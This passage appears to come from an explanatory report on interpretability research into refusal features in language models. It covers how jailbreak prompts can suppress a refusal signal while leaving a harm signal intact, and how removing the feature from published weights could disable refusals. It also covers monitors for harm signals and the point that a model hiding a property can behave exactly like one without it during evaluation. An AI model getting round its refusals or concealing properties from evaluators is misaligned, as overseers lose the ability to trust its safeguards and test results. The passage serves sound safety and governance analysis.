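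None of this shows what the feature does. It might detect that a request is harmful, or it might carry out the refusal after another part of the network has detected the harm. Hu and colleagues recommend finding predictions on which such accounts differ. If the feature detects harm, removing it should also change the model's answer when someone asks whether the request is harmful, but if it only carries out the refusal, that answer should stay the same. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found two separable signals, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place.

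To learn how the two signals are organised, a researcher could change the harm signal and see whether the refusal signal changes too, then repeat the test with the refusal signal held fixed. Self-repair complicates these tests. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones.

A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a model that answered a particular jailbreak prompt would have refused it if the feature had been active. An average isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and 60 after a researcher restores the feature. It now refuses between 50 and 60 of the 90 prompts it had answered, depending on how many of the original 10 it still refuses. Restoring the feature therefore works for between 56 and 67 per cent of those 90 prompts, but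 the totals don't show which ones.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to establish, because the researcher has to specify what would have stayed the same. This seems too pessimistic for a single, exact change, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only the activation, which they could never do with a brain or a patient. Claims about "the refusal feature" in general are harder to establish. Restoring the feature may alter other signals, and later components may compensate, so the researcher has to decide whether to let them. A clear result for one prompt also does not show that the same change would stop other jailbreaks.

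Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same. They cite evidence that when a sparse autoencoder is retrained, the wider set of directions its features span is more stable than the individual features. A claim about a shared core of refusal features may therefore hold up better than a claim about one numbered feature.

| Experiment | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
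|---|---|---|
| Compare the feature on refused and answered prompts | "The feature predicts refusal on prompts like these" | "The model uses the feature to refuse" |
| Add or remove the feature | "Changing the feature changes refusal on the tested prompts" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
| Remove it and ask the model whether the request is harmful | "The feature affects refusal more than the judgement of harm" | "Nothing else produces refusals" |
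| Rerun one jailbreak with the feature restored | "The model would have refused this prompt" | "Restoring the feature stops jailbreaks" |
| Repeat with other prompts, formats and models | "The effect holds across the tested range" | "The effect will hold in use" |

### What a developer or regulator could conclude

Suppose a developer reports that a feature makes its model refuse, and supports this by adding and removing the feature. A regulator could conclude that the model's refusals would offer little protection if the developer published the weights, because anyone with a copy could remove the feature too. This follows from the experiment even if nobody knows what the feature does, because an attacker would make the same change.

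The developer could also use the feature to study how the model handles requests like those the developer tested. Strengthening the feature may not make the model safer, since in Joad and colleagues' tests doing so also made models refuse harmless requests. An inactive feature doesn't show that a request is harmless, because a jailbreak may have switched off the refusal signal without changing the signal for harm. A monitor for the harm signal might work better, though the developer would have to test it on jailbreaks that weren't used to build it.

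The regulator could not conclude that the model will refuse a new kind of attack. More testing of the model's behaviour would help, but it has a similar limit. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) points out that a model that hides a property during an evaluation can behave exactly like a model that doesn't have it. If a developer reports that it looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, a regulator should ask how often the same method finds deception in models that are known to deceive. A report that the method found nothing in the new model would be useful evidence if it also said that the method had caught 60 of 100 known cases, but not if it gave no such figure.
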